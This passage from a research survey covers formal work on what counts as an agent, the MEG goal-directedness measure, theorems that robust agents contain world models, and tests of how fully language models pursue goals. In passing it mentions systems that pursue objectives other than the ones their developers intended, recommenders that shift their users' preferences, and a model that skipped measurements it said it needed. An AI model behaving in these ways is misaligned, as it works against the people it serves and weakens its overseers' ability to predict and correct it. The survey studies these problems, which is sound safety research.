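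Leventov also found no clear boundary between mechanism variables and object-level variables. The recommender's model of its user looks like a mechanism because it describes how the user's opinions work, yet the group draws it at the object level. Kenton and colleagues themselves correct an earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt that drew a policy as an object-level variable. Leventov also thought it dangerous to treat mechanisms as fixed within each round for agents that can reflect, because a person may change policy after a single event.

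Leventov also objected to the word "agent" and suggested "consequentialist" instead. He argued that most readers already have an intuition or a favourite theory about agents, which they must resist while reading. They usually think of agents as physical things, so they find it odd that a thermostat becomes one in combination with its design process.

Everitt addressed the practical side of this criticism when another reader asked how much computation the method needs. Everitt replied that the work's main value is conceptual clarification, and that the availability of practical algorithms is "almost irrelevant" to it. A reader objected that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded having put the point slightly too strongly. It matters that someone could in principle run the experiment, because this gives the concept of an agent a definite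 meaning, but no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment.

The published claim also became more modest. The 2022 abstract describes an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data". The 2023 journal version, whose abstract appears in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), claims to discover the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The new wording answers much of Leventov's complaint about method. It does not answer Carey's objection, because an experiment that nobody will ever run also needs a set of variables.

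### Learning in context, and the choice of variables

A forum user named Dalcy found the paper enlightening as philosophy, but listed problems researchers would have to solve before applying it to real systems. One was how it classifies frozen policies. Dalcy imagined three such policies. The first has learned to go left because the cheese was always there, and it keeps going left after the cheese moves, so it seems right to say it is not an agent. The second sees where the cheese is and heads for it. The third is a language model with fixed weights in a simulated world, which detects that gravity has weakened, reasons about this and moves differently.

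Dalcy considered both the language model and the policy that sees the cheese to be agents. Under the paper's account of trained policies, neither is an agent, because the rule that turns its observations into actions stays the same. The modeller could, however, treat the language model's in-context learning as the mechanism and the resulting behaviour as the policy. On this second reading, the model would adapt to the change in gravity and count as an agent. Everitt's repeated games support this reading when the model plays many rounds within one context. A model that adapts without retraining also resembles Everitt's "proper agents", but he had not worked out that concept, and the definition alone does not determine which reading to use.

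Dalcy's next example was a Minecraft-like world with one variable for the colour of each location. Agents move around, so no single location is an agent, but Dalcy guessed that the procedure would label everything as an agent. The procedure needs more abstract variables, and the paper gives no method for finding them. Dalcy also objected that the procedure doesn't allow for degrees of agency, since the slightest response to a change marks a variable as a decision, and that it doesn't account for agents composed of smaller agents.

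The paper anticipates the point about variables. It states that a choice of variables is a *frame*, and that the words "decision" and "utility" have meaning only within one. Its example has a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
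| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these descriptions is wrong, because someone chose a blueprint to get a thermometer that reads correctly. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton had no supporting results but expected that merging variables would usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, though not the number of agents or the labels.

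*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence its main thesis. Its 16 authors include Jonathan Richens, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, but not Everitt. The paper holds that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each of these depends on a prior choice by the observer. Its argument about the source of actions relies directly on Kenton and colleagues' point about causal variables.

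Its argument about adaptation is relevant to Dalcy's examples. A policy that assigns an action to each state is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but fixed if the observer notes that the same input always produces the same action. Goals are no easier to identify, since a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than the thermometer example supports. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can still measure it because they know how to convert between frames. The paper offers no comparable rules for agency. It mentions predictive power as a possible criterion for preferring some frames over others, but leaves that question and a formal proof to later work.

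### From a definition to a measure

Predictive power was already the basis of a measure that two authors of *Discovering Agents* had helped to develop. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), Everitt among them, start *Measuring Goal-Directedness* from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better one can predict a policy $\pi$ by supposing that it pursues a utility $\mathcal{U}$ than by guessing at random:

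$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each possible level of expected utility, the set $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$ contains the most random policy that achieves it. The measure can therefore detect that a system is pursuing a goal even when it does so imperfectly.

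Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction in $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$ also gives this move a probability of 0.8, and its expected log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because reliable failure also counts as evidence of a goal under this measure.

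When the utility is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent must reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They first made a good policy worse by adding random actions. With one random action in ten, the policy scored 2.4 for the environment's reward function and 26.1 for the best utility function found by a search with a small neural network. With five in ten, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9.

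They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and scored the optimal policy each time:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward function | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies can do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal, so the score for the true reward mostly falls. The score from the search over utility functions stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered. With one goal square, the search gave a lower score than the true reward function did. This can happen because the search may not find the best utility function, so its score is only a lower bound.

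MEG answers several of the earlier objections. It comes in degrees, as Dalcy wanted, and a frozen policy can have a high score. It also doesn't require mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues say that *Discovering Agents* left "undefined" what makes a variable a mechanism, which was also Carey's complaint. They show that the older procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when the modeller draws the mechanisms separately, although the causal model is essentially the same either way. MEG gives both versions the same score.

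The choice of variables still matters a great deal. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, any deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the modeller overlooks the variable that a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence may not mean a lack of goals. Computing the score also requires running various policies in the environment, and may be intractable for large systems.

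MEG also has a weakness that Kenton and colleagues had criticised in an earlier definition, which was based on how far a goal compresses the description of a system's behaviour. Both depend only on what the system actually does. For example, Dalcy's policy that always goes left scores 0.69 while the cheese is always on the left, and 0 once the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, although the policy has not changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour under interventions as well, which would restore the test of adaptation from *Discovering Agents*, but they leave this for later.

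Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) challenge the whole approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal if the grid contains no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But MEG scores every policy 0 when no choice affects the utility, which seems right. They acknowledge the zero in the case without cheese, and reply that all behaviour is then equally goal-directed.

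Their argument about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one grid fits all of these goals. They also add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it, and is not an objective measure of the system. They ask only that researchers state their assumptions and use such measures in suitable settings, and do not call the measures misguided. This is close to the position of MacDermott and colleagues, who had already made the score relative to a set of variables.

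## Whether the theory applies to trained networks, 2022 to 2026

The path test identifies the variables an optimal agent might benefit from influencing, given the utility in the diagram. A trained network can differ from that agent in two ways. It may have learned a different objective from the one its developers rewarded, as a forum commenter pointed out to Everitt in 2019. It may also lack a causal model of its surroundings and rely on behaviours that were rewarded in training. Such a network may stop acting on the diagram's incentives when circumstances change.

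Everitt and several colleagues at Google DeepMind have worked mainly on the second problem. They have tried to prove that any agent that can cope with enough different situations must have a *world model*, meaning information about how its environment responds to actions. The agent does not have to store this information explicitly, as long as someone could recover it from the agent's behaviour.

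### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and has one utility. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and its own:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

The environment then changes through local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The change may also be a mixture of interventions, each happening with a given probability. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

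Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret stays within $\delta$ under every such mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the utility. If the regret is zero, the model has exactly the right arrows and probabilities. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on expected utility.

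The proof imagines a questioner who can ask for the agent's policy under any mixture and who looks for the points where the policy switches. Suppose a system must say whether a patient has a disease, without seeing any symptoms, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the probability of disease is $q$, answering "yes" is better than answering "no" by $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. The questioner now proposes a mixture in which nothing changes with probability $p$, and someone cures the patient with probability $1-p$. After a cure, "no" is better by 1. An optimal system therefore switches its answer when

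$$p(2q-1) = 1-p.$$

If it switches at $p = 0.625$, then $q = 0.8$. The questioner can repeat this while setting a risk factor such as smoking to different values, and so learn how strongly the disease depends on that factor. Richens and Everitt extend this idea to the whole graph, including variables that the agent never observes.

They present the result partly as an answer to the objection that nobody has the causal graph, because a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, which people can extract from it. They also cite as evidence a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a GPT model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found that the model represented the state of the board internally. When the team altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in the training data.

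The theorem has two demanding conditions. The agent must have low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision must not influence anything else that affects the utility. The second condition allows a system that diagnoses a disease but excludes one that treats it. It also rules out instrumental control incentives, which require a path from the decision through another variable to the utility, so the theorem doesn't cover the systems that the path test would flag. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these systems, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

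### Carey's assessment in 2024

In his thesis, Carey asked how much this theorem helps people use incentive analysis in practice. He pointed out that real AI systems cannot respond well to every possible change, so the theorem does not guarantee that they have a causal model. Even a system that has one may store it across thousands or millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or modify it.

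Carey also noticed that the model in the theorem does not match the definitions of the incentives. The definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on a nested hypothetical that nobody can bring about, so an agent has little reason to learn what would happen in it. The model recovered in the theorem gives only the effects of interventions, which do not always determine what would happen in such hypotheticals. To measure the strength of an incentive, researchers would therefore need further assumptions or more testable definitions.

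Strength had mattered in Carey's own work on shutdown, where safety depends on exactly how an agent responds to an instruction and how a human overseer responds to the agent.

By 2024 only a handful of researchers had put the incentive concepts to practical use. Carey cited the path-specific objectives that he, Farquhar and Everitt had proposed. In a toy model, these reduced how often a recommender changed its users' preferences. He also cited Ward and colleagues, who had devised a behavioural counterpart of the instrumental control incentive and applied it to language models. One obstacle was the information needed to train a recommender to ignore its effect on users. Designers need either the system's own causal model of that effect or data on how preferences develop without it. Most advanced systems do not use explicit causal models, and the user data may be expensive. The safer system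 may also perform worse.

Carey advised researchers to start from a safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and then look for applications. He also wanted them to test whether advanced systems have causal models, and to find ways of extracting those models.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

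A year later, the DeepMind researchers proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The world model to recover is the set of transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

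The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, meaning it takes a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, so the agent need not be optimal.

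The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and a robot can always return to the button after pressing it. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It turns left first, and the door then opens at most $k$ times in 100 presses.
- It turns right first, and the door then opens more than $k$ times in 100 presses.

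The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so its only real choice is the first turn. The direction it turns shows which outcome is more likely. An optimal robot turns right when $k$ is below 30 and left when $k$ is 30 or more, so the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

A robot that is less than optimal may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that if the true transition probability is $p$, the error is at most

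$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

In the example, 100 presses correspond to a depth of 201. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.42/180} \approx 0.048$. The same bound holds even for a robot with $\delta = 0.9$ if its goals involve 900 presses.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the button opened the door only 1% of the time, the bound for 100 presses and $\delta = 0.1$ would be about 0.010, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while containing almost no information about an unlikely accident.

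Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its policy may reveal nothing about any transition probability, so such an agent doesn't need a world model. For instance, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. This matters for methods that make agents short-sighted, such as MONA, because the shorter an agent's planning horizon, the less assurance the theorem gives that anyone could recover a world model from the agent's choices.

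Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The procedure could see only the agents' choices. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell as the agents gained experience and as the experimenters used deeper goals:

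| Steps of experience | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 50 | Error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well on average. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but it does not show whether an ordinary network would form one.

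The recovered model also contains less information than a causal influence diagram. Transition probabilities generally do not show which of two variables affects the other when both change in the same step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The procedure takes the list of states as given, so someone must still decide which variables describe the world.

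### Extensions and a qualification in 2026

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time. It would succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. For the door, with 100 presses and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 0.074 for a randomising agent, compared with 0.048 for one that never randomises.

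The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It applies even when all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. There is also no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It needs to know only which option is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

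Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. The original proof uses goals that can offer an enormous number of alternative sequences, one for each order in which the door might open and stay shut. Goals with just two alternatives are enough for an agent that does not randomise, and the error then shrinks faster as the depth increases.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the theorem's main condition. They prove that if an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone and is not optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. An agent that does 1% worse than the best policy at a step it must complete 500 times succeeds less than 1% as often, because the shortfall compounds. This result is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it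 undermines the hope of making the recovered model arbitrarily accurate by giving an imperfect agent ever deeper goals.

Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, so the agent's failures elsewhere do not matter. If $\delta$ is below one half, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a)).$$

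For a transition probability of 0.3, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, this comes to about 0.032. About 0.026 of that comes from the second term, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. The tester must also supply the true transition probability, so the procedure can check whether an agent understands a step that the tester already understands, such as logging in to a website, but it cannot fill in a causal graph that nobody knows.

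### Predicting what an agent will do

Proving that an agent has a world model does not show which model it has. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who has seen an agent only in its training environment and wants to predict its choices elsewhere. They assume that the agent does what is best according to its own world model, and that this model correctly describes the effects of each decision in training.

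Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The developers want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular value. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything the observer has seen, including how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. The models disagree about the new patients:

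| | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, and an observer cannot tell which it has from its past behaviour. The observer can infer only that B's advantage over A, according to the system's model, is between $-0.4$ and $0.8$.

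Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision by the agent after an intervention. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in training. Watching the agent in several environments can also narrow the possible decisions. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

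These limits are compatible with the 2024 theorem, because it assumes a questioner who can obtain the agent's policy under every local intervention and so already knows what the agent will do after such changes. Developers who have seen a system only in training and a few tests are much closer to the position of Bellot and colleagues' observer.

The paper also addresses the other half of the original objection, that the agent may have learned the wrong objective. Suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health instead of the biomarker its developers chose. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related cannot make any prediction. But if the system counts at least 90% of the patients with a healthy biomarker as healthy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, B's advantage over A is still at least $-0.64$, compared with $-0.4$ when the system pursues the biomarker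 itself. The 90% figure is hard to justify, because records of the biomarker do not show what the system values.

An observer cannot infer some of a system's beliefs from its training behaviour, however much of it they see. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show whether a system regards its decisions as counterfactually fair, because every possible record is consistent with both perfect fairness and large unfairness. In the medical example, knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range of possible choices, but an observer would need a source for that knowledge other than the agent's behaviour.

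### Testing how fully language models pursue a goal

The incentive theorems also assume that an agent makes full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do so. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

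$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_c - r_0}.$$

Here $r$ is the model's average result, $r_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $r_c$ is the best average result an agent with the model's capabilities could achieve. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. If its towers average 16 cm, when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its abilities would average 17 cm, its score is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 by making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues thought earlier measures, including MEG, had failed to separate goal-directedness from ability in this way.

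To estimate a model's abilities, they tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In the first task, the model had to measure the blocks with a noisy instrument and build a tall tower. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it had to build these two towers despite random errors and distracting passages from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all these demands.

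Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their shortfall was too small to be sure it was real. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

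The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Goal-directedness did not simply follow ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, though they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

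Newer models have replaced all eight, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the environment's responses. More importantly for the original objection, the tests cover only goals given in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

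Behavioural tests cannot easily distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of interest in the goal, a problem also raised in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). In its experiments, a language-model agent coped well with tasks that included instrumental goals and with changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The study also uses probes to look for information about the goal in the network's internal activations before and after the agent reasons. Such probes can find knowledge that an agent has but fails to use, which behavioural tests would miss.
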